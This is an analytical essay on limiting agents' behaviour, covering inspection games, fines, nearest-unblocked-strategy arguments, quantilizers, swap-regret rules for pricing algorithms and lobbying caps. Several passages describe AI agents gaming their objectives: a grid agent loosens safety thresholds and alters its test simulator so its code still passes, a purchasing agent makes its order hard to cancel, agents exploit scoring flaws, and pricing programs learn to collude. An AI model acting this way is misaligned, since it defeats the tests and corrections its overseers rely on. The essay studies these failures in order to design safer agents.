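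To reduce violations in this game, the designer has to change the inspector's payoffs. If an inspection costs 0.4 instead of 1, violations fall to 10%. If catching a violation is worth 8 instead of 4, they fall to 12.5%. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* presents a model in which harsher punishment can make things worse. A high fine keeps violations rare, which narrows the range of monitoring the authorities can sustain, and this loss may outweigh the fine's deterrent effect.

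One reply is that the inspector can commit to a rate. Suppose the sanction is 50, and the inspector promises to check 21% of cases and is known to keep the promise. A violation then gains the player 10 but brings an average sanction of 10.5, so the player complies every time. The size of the sanction matters again, because with a sanction of 100, checking 11% of cases would be enough to deter violations.

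The promise to inspect is hard to keep. Once everyone complies, the inspector pays for checks that find nothing, and an inspector who earns money only from catches would rather stop. Someone harmed by the violations has to keep paying for the checks even when they find nothing. A program that picks cases at random can help, provided nobody can quietly lower the inspection rate.

Another reply is to make monitoring automatic. If a check costs 0.04, violations in the game above fall to 1%, and if checks are free, the inspector can check everything. Software that records every payment comes close to free checking. With misleading emails, a program might flag suspicious cases but leave a person to read them. That person's time is expensive, so the same game arises at the review stage.

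### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker tested the inspection game on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. The participants first earned money in a quiz, and the experimenters then made half of them inspectors. Each of the 30 rounds used new groups of four, with two people who could steal from each other and one inspector for each. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Inspectors gave up 5 points to inspect and received 10 if they uncovered a theft. The punishment was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for the other 15. Half of the experiment began with the lower punishment and the other half with the higher one.

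In equilibrium, the higher punishment should cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave thefts at 50%. Inspections fell, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but by much less than predicted, and thefts fell too. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports the same two effects from what appears to be the same experiment, and adds that people learn only slowly in such situations.

If inspectors are slow to change how often they check, that alone can explain why heavier punishment reduced theft. Suppose inspectors check half the time whatever the punishment is. With a punishment of 6, a thief gains 5 and loses 3 on average, so stealing is profitable. Raising the punishment to 25 increases the average loss to 12.5, which makes stealing unprofitable. Rauhut and Junker accordingly conclude that punishment deters people because their rationality is limited. If they are right, heavier sanctions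 may deter less as both sides become better strategists, so the experiment supports sanctions on very capable agents less strongly than the fall in thefts suggests.

Players who meet repeatedly have other options. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2015), an employee chose between working and shirking while an employer chose whether to inspect. Shirking saved the employee 15 points of effort but lost them a wage of 20 points if they were caught, so the employer had to inspect in 75% of rounds to deter it. If the game were played only once, employees would also shirk 75% of the time in equilibrium. In the experiment, employers inspected in 70% of rounds and employees shirked in 46%. At that inspection rate, shirking earned an average of 21 points and working earned 20, so an employee who thought only of the current round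 would always have shirked.

In other sessions, the employer could spend up to 5 points after an inspection to take three times as many from the employee. A selfish employer in a single round would never do so, yet shirking fell to 29%. It fell to the same level when the employer could use the points only to give a reward. When employers no longer had to inspect first, shirking fell to 15% with rewards, but sanctions became no more effective. Employers who had both tools relied mainly on rewards.

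A designer can therefore pay agents to comply with a limit instead of penalizing them for breaking it. But the size of the reward or sanction for each point spent matters. Nosenzo and colleagues found no significant change in shirking in sessions where each point the employer spent gave or took away only one point. Rewards also have to be paid for as long as they work, whereas a threat that works perfectly costs nothing because it never has to be carried out.

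### When a fine works as permission

In all these calculations, a sanction makes a violation less attractive. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) describe a case where the opposite seems to have happened. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The contract specified no consequence for lateness.

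After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random began to fine parents who were at least ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time. A babysitter then earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week.

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
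|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centres with the fine and didn't fall when the fine ended. Poor detection can't explain this, because a teacher was waiting with the child and parents knew they would be noticed. The size of the fine doesn't explain it either. The fine was too small to stop a parent for whom another half hour was worth 20 shekels, but a small fine should still leave lateness unchanged or reduce it a little.

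Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information, and they sketch a game to show how. Before the fine, parents didn't know whether a centre would refuse to keep their child if they were late too often. In the game, some owners are willing to exclude a child and others will go no further than a fine. Parents can't tell which kind they face, so they hold back. When the owner posts a fine of 10 shekels, parents conclude that a fine is the worst that can happen, and they still believe this after the owner removes the fine. Lateness also rose gradually over the first few weeks of the fine, as it would if parents were testing how the centre reacted.

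On another reading, which fits the paper's title, parents who made a teacher wait had felt bad about relying on the teacher's goodwill. Once there was a fine, they could think of the extra time as a service they had paid for.

Either way, the deterrence condition still holds if S includes everything the player expects to lose. Suppose the fear of exclusion, or the embarrassment, had deterred a parent as much as a 20-shekel fine would. Replacing it with a 10-shekel fine halves the price of lateness. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would have kept parents on time.

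The study became famous, but the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted it. In criticism that the economics site Econlib quoted in 2005, he said that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he had not been allowed to speak to the teachers.

Gneezy and Rustichini responded to some of Rubinstein's suggestions in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), which describes a further field study of ten centres over 18 weeks. This time they had records for each family, and the managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Six centres introduced the same 10-shekel fine. Lateness rose again, and it was higher still after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families that had often been late before. These results make a fluke less likely, but the same two people ran both studies, and their account of the second is a short note without a full analysis.

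Online surveys have found the opposite. Respondents asked to imagine the day-care situation said they would be less willing to be late if there was a fine, and their answers went back to the starting point once the fine was removed. A similar survey about reporting income for tax found the same pattern. People may not predict their own behaviour well, so the surveys don't refute the field results, but they do make it unsafe to assume that a fine will usually backfire.

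A laboratory experiment by Kube and Traxler (2010) suggests how both findings could be partly right. They studied mild legal sanctions in groups whose members could also punish one another. The legal sanctions displaced some of the members' own enforcement of the norm, as the pessimists would expect, but compliance still rose overall and enforcement cost less.

A designer who fears the day-care effect can make clear that a heavier consequence remains possible. A centre could fine parents for the first three late pick-ups and state that a fourth puts the child's place at risk. Parents could then no longer take the fine to mean that nothing worse will follow once they have paid.

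## The case for changing how the agent chooses

A barrier or a charge changes what an agent can gain from an action, but the agent still has its goal and keeps looking for ways to reach it. For example, the purchasing agent that can't spend $300 tells its owner the purchase is urgent. People who hold the third view expect that any agent that searches hard enough will find a way around a list of limits, so they would change how the agent chooses among its options.

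### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known argument for this view. If designers block the action an agent rates best, the agent will rate similar actions nearly as highly when they share the features that earned the first its rating. Its next choice is therefore likely to be a similar action that falls just outside the wording of the block.

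Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving them heroin. The programmers add a 100-point penalty for that, so it considers cocaine instead. They penalize every drug on the official list, and it plans to invent a new one. They penalize giving people any such drug, and it considers paying humans to do so. Each patch works until the AI can think of the next option, and eventually it may be able to stop the programmers from patching it.

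The patches in this story are penalties, so the argument counts against penalising actions as well as blocking them. A penalty deters only the action it covers, and the agent can take a similar action without penalty.

The argument doesn't apply to every agent or every task. Arbital's article lists three conditions:

- The agent searches for whatever serves its goal, so that when one route closes it tries others.
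- The range of options is too rich for the designers to describe completely. In noughts and crosses, a designer can ban the centre square and check that none of the other eight does the same job. Nobody can check every chemical that might work like heroin.
- The designers can't state exactly what they want. Chess has far too many positions to list, but a programmer can define checkmate exactly and never needs to patch the definition.

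These conditions help explain why the spending limit looked so strong and the email filter so weak. A designer can describe overspending completely but can't describe every way to mislead someone.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a similar argument, using the example of an AI agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designers could rule out both tricks once they knew about them, but they couldn't list every trick in advance.

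Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information a designer would have to supply. The bound is the product of two quantities. The first grows with the information needed to pick out a single safe outcome, and the second is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer would have to describe before one turned out to be achievable. In their example, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

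That figure depends on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A person who knows that one blackout is bad can infer that most others are too. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the agent can generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. They argue that the requirement stays huge, but their argument assumes that similar outcomes are achievable in the same circumstances. The theorem is therefore good evidence against listing outcomes one by one, but weaker evidence against an agent that has learned general concepts.

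A critic in the comments on Arbital's article accepted the reasoning but doubted that it would matter much. He said sensible developers wouldn't build a system that maximizes something apart from a few patched exceptions, because that plan is obviously hopeless. The reply was that advanced agents will probably end up maximizing something over a rich range of options, whatever their designers intend. Both sides agree that patching is a poor plan, but they disagree about how easily a designer can avoid building an agent that needs it.

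### Why capping the goal is not enough

The problem may be that the agent's goal always rewards getting more. If so, a designer could cap the goal so that the agent gains nothing from exceeding the cap.

Suppose a purchasing agent gets one point if at least 100 units of some part arrive, and no more for a larger delivery. Suppliers sometimes lose shipments. If the agent orders 100 units, it has a 95% chance of receiving them all. If it orders 1,000 from several suppliers, it has a 99.9% chance of receiving at least 100. The larger order has the higher expected score, so the agent orders 1,000.

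The cap removed the reward for units beyond the 100th, but the agent can still gain by becoming more certain of getting the first 100. Even after it orders 1,000 units, there is a 0.1% chance of failure that it can try to reduce. Part of that risk might be that its owner cancels the order, in which case the agent would gain by making the order hard to cancel.

Including the order's cost in the agent's goal helps a little. If the point is worth $10,000, the extra 4.9 percentage points are worth $490, or about 54 cents for each of the 900 extra units. The agent won't order 1,000 units if each costs more than that. But the designer has to include every relevant cost, including the cost to the owner of an order that can't be cancelled, and so soon has to make a list again.

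Another possibility is a satisficing agent, which accepts any action that is good enough. Suppose it will take any action with at least a 90% chance of success. Both orders now qualify, and the agent has no reason to prefer the smaller one. *New paper* (2015), a research summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also mentions the objection that a satisficing agent might build a second agent that maximizes. This would often be a very good way to reach the 90% threshold.

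Contributors to a discussion in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought suggest making AI systems risk-averse, so that each extra unit of what they want is worth less to them than the one before. For example, if an agent values an amount at its square root, 30 units for certain are worth about 5.5 to it and a 50% chance of 100 units is worth 5, so it would take the 30. Risk aversion could keep an agent from gambling on a dangerous plan when its owners offer it a modest reward for cooperating. It wouldn't stop the purchasing agent from ordering 1,000 units, because the larger order is the safer choice.

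### Quantilizers

An agent with a capped goal can still choose the most extreme action available. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization* (2016), limits this by picking at random from the best actions in a range the designer already trusts.

The designer starts with a trusted range D, which gives each action a probability D(a), such as how often a competent human buyer would take it. The designer also chooses a fraction q, such as 0.1. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to D. With q = 1, it imitates the buyers. As q shrinks towards zero, it behaves more like an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action in the range.

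The expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the trusted range. The proof is short. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. The actions it keeps had a total probability of q, and their probabilities must now add up to 1, so each one grows by a factor of 1/q. (If an action straddles the cut-off, it grows by less.) All other actions fall to zero. For every action, therefore,

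Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the harm from action a, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D) / q

The proof of the bound doesn't use the score, so the designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful or how the score goes wrong. For the same reason, searching for loopholes in the score can't break the bound.

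Suppose the trusted range contains 1,000 equally likely actions with scores from 1 to 1,000. One of them causes 1,000 units of harm and the rest cause none. In the worst case, the harmful action has the highest score.

| Rule | Actions it picks from | Average score | Chance of the harmful action | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate (q = 1) | 1,000 | 500.5 | 0.1% | 1 |
| q = 0.1 | 100 | 950.5 | 1% | 10 |
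| q = 0.01 | 10 | 995.5 | 10% | 100 |
| Take the best action | 1 | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

Moving from imitation to q = 0.1 nearly doubles the average score and raises expected harm to 10. Lowering q to 0.01 adds less than 5% to the score and multiplies expected harm by ten again. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a better score. If a rule can't multiply any action's probability by more than 1/q, it scores best by giving the full increase to the highest-scoring actions, as a quantilizer does.

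A rougher version is easy to build. A program can draw ten actions from the trusted range and take the one with the highest score. It can choose a harmful action only if that action is among the ten, and the chance of that is at most ten times the action's original probability. Expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of a single draw from the trusted range, the same bound as with q = 0.1.

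The inequality that limits harm also limits success. If only one trusted action in 10,000 would solve a hard problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it at most once in 1,000 attempts. To solve it reliably, the designer needs q = 0.0001, which allows expected harm up to 10,000 times that of the trusted range. Quantilizers therefore help least on problems that humans rarely solve, which is where people most want a powerful agent.

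The bound also depends on the trusted range being safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where such ranges come from and how the designer should estimate the harm in them or choose an acceptable level of risk. A designer who keeps lowering q will see the agent's score improve, possibly until the agent suddenly fails. In the table, an agent with q = 0.01 avoids the harmful action nine times in ten, so a few good trials would encourage the designer to lower q further.

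*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build other agents that quantilize. MIRI is more hopeful in its summary, because a quantilizer will rarely hand its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre within its trusted range. Both can be right, depending on how often the people it imitates use maximizers. If one human buyer in a million would hand the job to a maximizing program, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so on each choice. But programmers often write optimizing programs, so a quantilizer that imitates programmers has much less protection.

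### How quantilizers did in tests

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three simulated tasks in which the program's score differed from what the designer wanted. One program had to drive a car out of a valley, but its score rewarded being far to the right. Another had to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward. The third played pinball for points, in a game where a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

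In Carey's three tasks, agents trained to maximize the score scored points without doing what the designer wanted. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations, came closer than the maximizers to what the designer wanted in all three.

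Plain imitation of all the demonstrations was harder to beat. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat it at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. A designer who only wanted to avoid cheating could have had the agent imitate people and done about as well in those two tasks.

The pattern of results also didn't match the theory. The guarantee allows the score to overstate how well an action serves the designer, but requires a limit on how far the score can understate it. Only the pinball task met this condition, and quantilizing didn't beat imitation there. Carey mentions two likely sources of error: a real quantilizer works from only a sample of human behaviour, and a neural network only approximates the best part of that sample.

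The condition about understating also matters outside the laboratory. Human buyers may have useful habits that the score ignores, such as checking whether a part can be returned. These benefits can offset harms that the score also ignores, so the trusted range looks safe on average. A quantilizer can then select the buyers who score well because they skip the checks, which leaves the harms without the benefits that offset them.

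It is also unclear how to apply any of this to a large language model. One contributor to Forethought's discussion called training a quantilizer an open problem. Quantilizers still need a score for ranking actions. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* presents a research programme aimed at designing agents without any such score.

### Repeated choices and rivals

The bound covers a single choice, and MIRI warns in its summary that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster happens only if the agent takes a bad action three times in a row, and each bad action has a 1 in 1,000 chance in the trusted range. An agent that samples from that range causes the disaster once in a billion tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make each bad action ten times as likely, which makes the disaster 1,000 times as likely. Over n rounds, the factor can reach (1/q)ⁿ.

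The designer can restore the bound by treating a whole plan as one action and picking from the best tenth of plans, but performance drops sharply. With scores from 1 to 1,000 as before and independent choices over 100 rounds, the best tenth of trusted plans average about 551 per round, because good and bad rounds mostly cancel out within each plan. Quantilizing each round separately averages 950.5.

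If the harm in each round depends only on that round's action, the designer can have both, because a bound that holds in each round also holds for the total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes a similar assumption and extends quantilizers to Markov decision processes, a standard model in which each action changes the situation the agent faces next. It also gives a reasonably fast method for computing what the agent should do. But many worrying harms build up over several steps. In the data leak, reading the database is harmless until the agent sends the email.

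Rivals cause a different problem, because the proof treats the harm from each action as fixed. This assumption holds if a rival reacts only to the action the agent takes, since the designer can count the reaction as part of the harm. It fails if the rival can learn how the agent chooses and prepare for it.

For example, suppose an online market has 1,000 listings and human buyers choose evenly among them. A fraudster can pay $5 to take over a listing and make it look attractive enough to score among the best 100. If a buyer picks that listing, the fraudster takes $1,000 from the buyer. With human buyers, the fraud costs $5 and earns an average of $1 per purchase, so nobody tries it and the trusted range has an expected harm of zero.

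A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 listings, so the same fraud now earns $10 on average, and the agent's expected loss is also $10. Under the bound, that loss should have been at most ten times zero, which is zero. Other fraudsters can add traps and still earn an average of $10 each, until traps fill all 100 places and the agent loses $1,000 every time.

The inequality still holds if the designer measures both sides with the traps in place. With 100 traps, human buyers would lose an average of $100, so the bound would be ten times that, or $1,000. But the designer's records come from before the traps existed. To use the bound, the designer would have to predict how rivals will respond to the quantilizer, which is the kind of estimate that quantilizing was supposed to avoid.

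Quantilizing still makes the agent a less attractive target. A seller who sets a trap for an agent that always takes the top listing could earn $1,000 from one purchase, and deterring that seller would take a sanction or set-up cost of $1,000. Any sanction or set-up cost above $10 is enough to deter a trap aimed at a quantilizer, so the market could protect a quantilizer by requiring a modest deposit from every seller.

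### Limiting optimization during training

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result in favour of limited optimization, which they call Goldilocks' Law. In their model, an agent that knows nothing about its environment is useless but safe, because causing serious harm takes skill. A very capable agent that fully optimizes a flawed reward is catastrophic. They show that an agent between these extremes can do better than both.

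Their agent chooses its behaviour to maximize

λ × (expected reward) − (distance from safe behaviour)

where the safe behaviour is the best an agent could do without any knowledge, and λ is the pressure to optimize. At λ = 0 the agent keeps to the safe behaviour, and as λ grows it comes closer to pure optimization. The theorem says that however little information the designer can supply about what people want, some reward using no more than that information, combined with some positive λ, beats the safe behaviour. It requires only that some of the equally promising safe behaviours sometimes turn out better than others.

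The result is plausible because a small push towards the reward helps whenever, among the safe behaviours, those with higher rewards tend to be truly better. The reward's flaws do most damage far from those safe behaviours. But the result only proves that a suitable reward and a suitable λ exist. It gives a designer no way to tell whether a particular reward is suitable or where to set λ, and the improvement could be tiny.

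Developers of language models already do something similar. During reinforcement learning, they often penalize a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, or stop the training early, as Marklund and colleagues note. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains why such limits may not be enough. A small change can still exploit a scoring mistake close to where the model started. In one case Wahi reports, a revised prompt raised a system's pass rate on one measure from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects, its actual task.

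The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over all the model's behaviour. Wahi cites a bound on it that works out at 1.40 for taking the best of ten samples. If training raises the probability of one dangerous action from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 and keeps the relative probabilities of all other actions the same, the divergence is only about 0.08. Yet the action has become 10,000 times as likely, whereas taking the best of ten could make it at most ten times as likely. A limit on average distance therefore doesn't give the protection against rare disasters that a quantilizer does.

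### Regulating how algorithms set prices

A regulator can also make rules about how an agent chooses. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes such a proposal for the programs many online sellers use to set prices. Researchers have found that some of these programs learn to keep prices high together without being told to. Inspecting their code won't reveal any intention to collude, and if a regulator banned a list of tactics, the programs would switch to the nearest unblocked strategy.

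The table shows one seller's profit per round in a simple market with two sellers.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Charge high | 10 | 2 |
| Charge low | 15 | 6 |

A seller earns more by charging low whatever its rival does, so in a single round both sellers charge low and earn 6 each. Over many rounds, two programs may learn to answer any price cut with one of their own, and both then keep charging high and earn 10 each. But given the prices its rival charged, each could have earned 15 by charging low. The gap of 5 per round is its regret. Hartline's proposal requires sellers to use programs whose regret shrinks towards zero over time, which rules out two programs that keep charging high but allows two that charge low.

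The proposal uses a demanding measure called swap regret. Ordinary regret compares a seller's results with those of the best single price. Suppose a seller charges $10 in 50 rounds and $6 in another 50. A price of $8 throughout would have earned $5 more per round in the first 50 and $5 less in the rest, so the same in total, and no other single price would have earned more. The seller therefore has no ordinary regret, but swap regret counts the $250 it could have gained by charging $8 only in the rounds when it charged $10.

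The stricter measure matters when a rival is strategic. Many simple learning programs favour whatever has worked best on average so far. Hartline analyses a game in which a rival behaves one way for the first half, until the program's averages favour a certain response, and then switches. While the averages adjust, the rival earns a profit that it could not get from a fixed strategy. A program with vanishing swap regret prevents this in such games, because it judges each action by the rounds in which it took that action.

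This proposal requires programs to optimize more thoroughly in one respect, while a quantilizer optimizes less. Colluding programs hold back from profitable price cuts, which hurts customers. Whether a change in how agents choose helps or harms therefore depends on who benefits when they hold back.

A regulator can estimate swap regret from sales data without seeing the code, and any seller can comply without waiting for its rivals. The test Hartline describes will very probably pass a program whose regret is below the chosen limit and fail one whose regret is more than twice the limit. The test requires the program to try every price now and then, and halving the limit takes about four times as much data. A seller that charges too much out of ignorance also fails, so the regulator doesn't have to prove intent.

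The test's main weakness is that the regulator usually doesn't know a seller's costs, so the test uses whatever costs make the seller's regret smallest. In a simulation that Hartline reports, programs settled on high prices and still passed, because their prices looked competitive for sellers with higher costs. The rule also needs a penalty for violations, since a colluding seller earns more than a competitive one.

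### The argument for trained restraint

Companies that train language models rely heavily on a less mathematical approach, in which they write down how a model should behave and train it to behave that way. Anthropic calls its document for Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Both contain some firm prohibitions, but much of each consists of general principles that the model has to apply to each situation.

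Anthropic's constitution gives reasons for relying mostly on judgement. It acknowledges that firm rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can lead to bad results where they don't serve their purpose.

The strongest argument for changing how the agent chooses is that training can cover actions no one listed. A model that has learned to protect confidential information can refuse to email the contents of a database or read them aloud on a call, even if nobody thought to block those actions. Training can also lead an agent to act when it should, such as by shipping goods it has sold because it promised to. A well-trained agent may also recognize the rare case where breaking a rule is right, as when an ambulance runs a red light.

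All of this depends on how training generalizes. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* warns that an agent with a patched goal may pick a strategy just as dangerous as the banned one. Trained restraint avoids this only if the model learns from a correction to avoid a broader kind of conduct. Arbital's article argues that it probably won't, because what people value is so complicated that no set of human-labelled examples will cover every way to go wrong.

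Language models weaken that argument but don't refute it. They learn from vast amounts of human writing before anyone corrects them, so the correction can build on some existing grasp of words like "poisonous" and "misleading". But a model that grasps a concept may still not act on it. Marklund and colleagues say their theorem covers rewards based on a constitution, so a model that became a powerful maximizer of such a reward would have the same problem. They also point out that a model whose training has ended isn't explicitly maximizing anything, and leave open whether it may behave as if it were.

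Trained restraint also can't guarantee an agent's behavior the way a barrier can, and its effects are harder to calculate than those of a fine. Experiments have tested how well it holds up against rivals that lack it.

Supporters of the three views disagree on four questions that evidence can help to answer. One is whether a limit on every competitor reduces their total effort, as the hard limit did for the fleets, or can make them compete harder. Another is whether players find uses for the limit itself, for example by treating a maximum price as the price to charge. The case for sanctions depends on whether language-model agents respond to penalties as the deterrence condition predicts. The case for trained restraint depends on whether an agent can hold back without losing too much when its rivals don't, and on who is worse off if it does.

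## Whether capping every contestant reduces the total effort

A hard limit of 6 boats for each of the two fishing fleets cut the total from 20 boats to 12. That result depends on each boat bringing in its own catch. In a contest, every player puts in effort but only the winner gets the prize. When two companies bid for a government contract, for example, the loser can't recover what it spent preparing its bid. How much each company spends therefore depends on its chance of winning, which a cap can change.

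### A contest without a cap

Economists often model a contest as an all-pay auction. With two players, each chooses a bid without seeing the other's, the higher bid wins, and both players pay what they bid. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) applies this model to two lobbyists who give money to a politician in the hope of winning a contract or a licence. The politician can't openly sell the prize, so she keeps both contributions and awards the prize to the lobbyist who gave more.

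Suppose the prize is worth $10 million to the stronger lobbyist and $6 million to the weaker one. No pair of fixed bids is an equilibrium. If the weaker lobbyist bids $3 million, the stronger one does best by bidding slightly more. The weaker lobbyist has then wasted $3 million and would rather bid nothing. But if it bids nothing, the stronger lobbyist can cut its bid almost to zero, which gives the weaker one a reason to compete again. As in the inspection game, both players have to be unpredictable.

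In equilibrium, the stronger lobbyist picks any amount between 0 and 6 with equal likelihood. The weaker one bids nothing 40% of the time, and otherwise also picks evenly between 0 and 6. Neither can improve on this:

- If the weaker lobbyist bids b, it wins with probability b/6. That is worth b on average, which is what it pays, so every bid up to 6 leaves it with zero.
- If the stronger lobbyist bids b, it wins with probability 0.4 + b/10. That is worth 4 + b, so every bid up to 6 leaves it with 4.

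The stronger lobbyist bids 3 on average. The weaker one competes 60% of the time and bids 3 on average when it does, so its overall average is 1.8. Expected total spending is therefore 4.8. The stronger lobbyist wins the 40% of contests in which the weaker one bids nothing and half of the rest, for a total of 70%.

The prize is worth 6 even to the weaker lobbyist, yet the two together spend less than that. The weaker one often gives up because its rival can afford to outbid it, which economists call the discouragement effect. The stronger one takes advantage of this by bidding less than it could.

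### How a hard limit can raise spending

Now suppose no one can bid more than 2.9, and a coin toss settles ties. If both lobbyists bid 2.9, the weaker one has an even chance of winning 6, which is worth 3, so it gains 0.1 on average. The stronger one gains 5 − 2.9 = 2.1 on average. It would bid 2.91 to win outright, but the cap prevents that. Either lobbyist would lose for certain by bidding less, so both bidding 2.9 is an equilibrium, and total spending is 5.8.

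The cap lowers the stronger lobbyist's average bid only from 3 to 2.9, but it raises the weaker one's from 1.8 to 2.9, because the stronger lobbyist can no longer bid high enough to make competing pointless.

| Hard limit | Expected total | Stronger lobbyist wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 70% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 70% |
| 2.9 | 5.8 | 50% |
| 2.4 | 4.8 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 50% |

At a limit of 5, the weaker lobbyist would lose money by matching a bid of 5 every time, because an even chance of the prize is worth only 3 to it. Both lobbyists still randomize. The stronger one bids 5 a third of the time. The weaker one bids 5 in 20% of contests and nothing in 40%. Otherwise, each bids a random amount between 0 and 4, with every amount equally likely. Neither bids between 4 and 5, because such a bid costs more than a bid of 4 and wins no more often. The average bids remain 3 for the stronger lobbyist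 and 1.8 for the weaker one.

The total rises only for limits between 2.4 and 3. Above 3, the weaker lobbyist won't always match the limit. Below 2.4, both lobbyists bid the limit, but two such bids add up to less than 4.8. If the prize is worth v₁ to the stronger player and v₂ to the weaker one, expected spending without a cap is

v₂(v₁ + v₂) / (2v₁)

and a cap raises the total if it lies between half of that amount and v₂/2. For equal players this range disappears. Two lobbyists who both value the prize at 6 already spend 6 on average, and no cap can increase that. If the stronger lobbyist values the prize at 60 instead of 10, the total without a cap is only 3.3, and a limit of 2.9 raises it by three quarters.

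The cap also lets the player who values the prize less win more often. A limit of 2.9 lowers the winner's average value for the prize from 8.8 to 8. Che and Gale count this as a loss if the lobbyists' values match the public's. They add that a cap may help when a company lobbies against a large group such as consumers. Each consumer leaves the lobbying to the others, so the group bids less than the outcome is worth to its members, and a cap improves its chance of winning.

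A strict cap can also bring in new contestants. Suppose a third lobbyist values the prize at 5.4. Without a cap it bids nothing, because no bid would be profitable against the two stronger lobbyists. With a cap of 1.7, it can bid 1.7 for a one-in-three chance of the prize, which is worth 1.8 to it. The first two lobbyists alone would spend 3.4 under this cap, but all three together spend 5.1, more than the 4.8 spent without a cap.

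*Campaign finance regulation with competing interest groups* examines entry in a different lobbying model, where groups have limited budgets and must pay to take part. If no new groups can enter, contribution caps improve welfare by making the competition more even. If new groups can enter, a cap may lead to worse policies, or to better ones that aren't worth the costs of entry. It can even lead rival groups to lobby on an issue that nobody had lobbied on before.

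### When no one knows who the favourite is

Che and Gale's example takes the two values as given. A legislature usually sets one cap for many years of contests, without knowing who will compete in them or for what. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, therefore argue that a legislature should choose a cap based on its average effect. They prove that if all players' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, a lower cap always lowers expected total spending, although it can raise spending in particular contests.

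To see why, suppose each of two lobbyists is equally likely to value the prize at 10 or at 6, and they learn each other's values before they bid. The legislature caps bids at 2.9 in advance.

| Values | Share of contests | Total without a cap | Total with a limit of 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 25% | 10 | 5.8 |
| 10 and 6 | 50% | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 6 and 6 | 25% | 6 | 5.8 |
| Average | | 6.4 | 5.8 |

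The cap raises spending by 1 in the uneven contests but lowers it by 4.2 in the contests between two strong players, who would otherwise have competed hardest.

Matějka and colleagues go further and conclude that, if lobbying money is pure waste, the best cap is often zero, with the prize awarded at random. Suppose two lobbyists have private values for the prize, spread evenly between 0 and 10. In an uncapped contest, the winner values the prize at 6.7 on average, but the two lobbyists together spend 3.3, leaving a net value of 3.3 after rounding. A random draw gives the prize to someone who values it at 5 on average, and the net value is also 5 because neither lobbyist spends anything.

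The result on average spending doesn't settle whether a cap reduces total effort when one side is regularly stronger, such as an incumbent company that faces a newcomer every few years. The contestants' values then come from different distributions, and the same uneven contest keeps recurring. The designer can foresee this just by knowing that there is a lasting favourite, without knowing the exact values.

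Luck weakens the effect of a cap too. In an all-pay auction, the player who spends the most wins the prize, however small the lead. In a lottery contest, a player's chance of winning equals their share of total spending, so a player who spends twice as much as their only rival wins two times in three. *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) cites a result by Fang that caps don't increase total spending in lottery contests.

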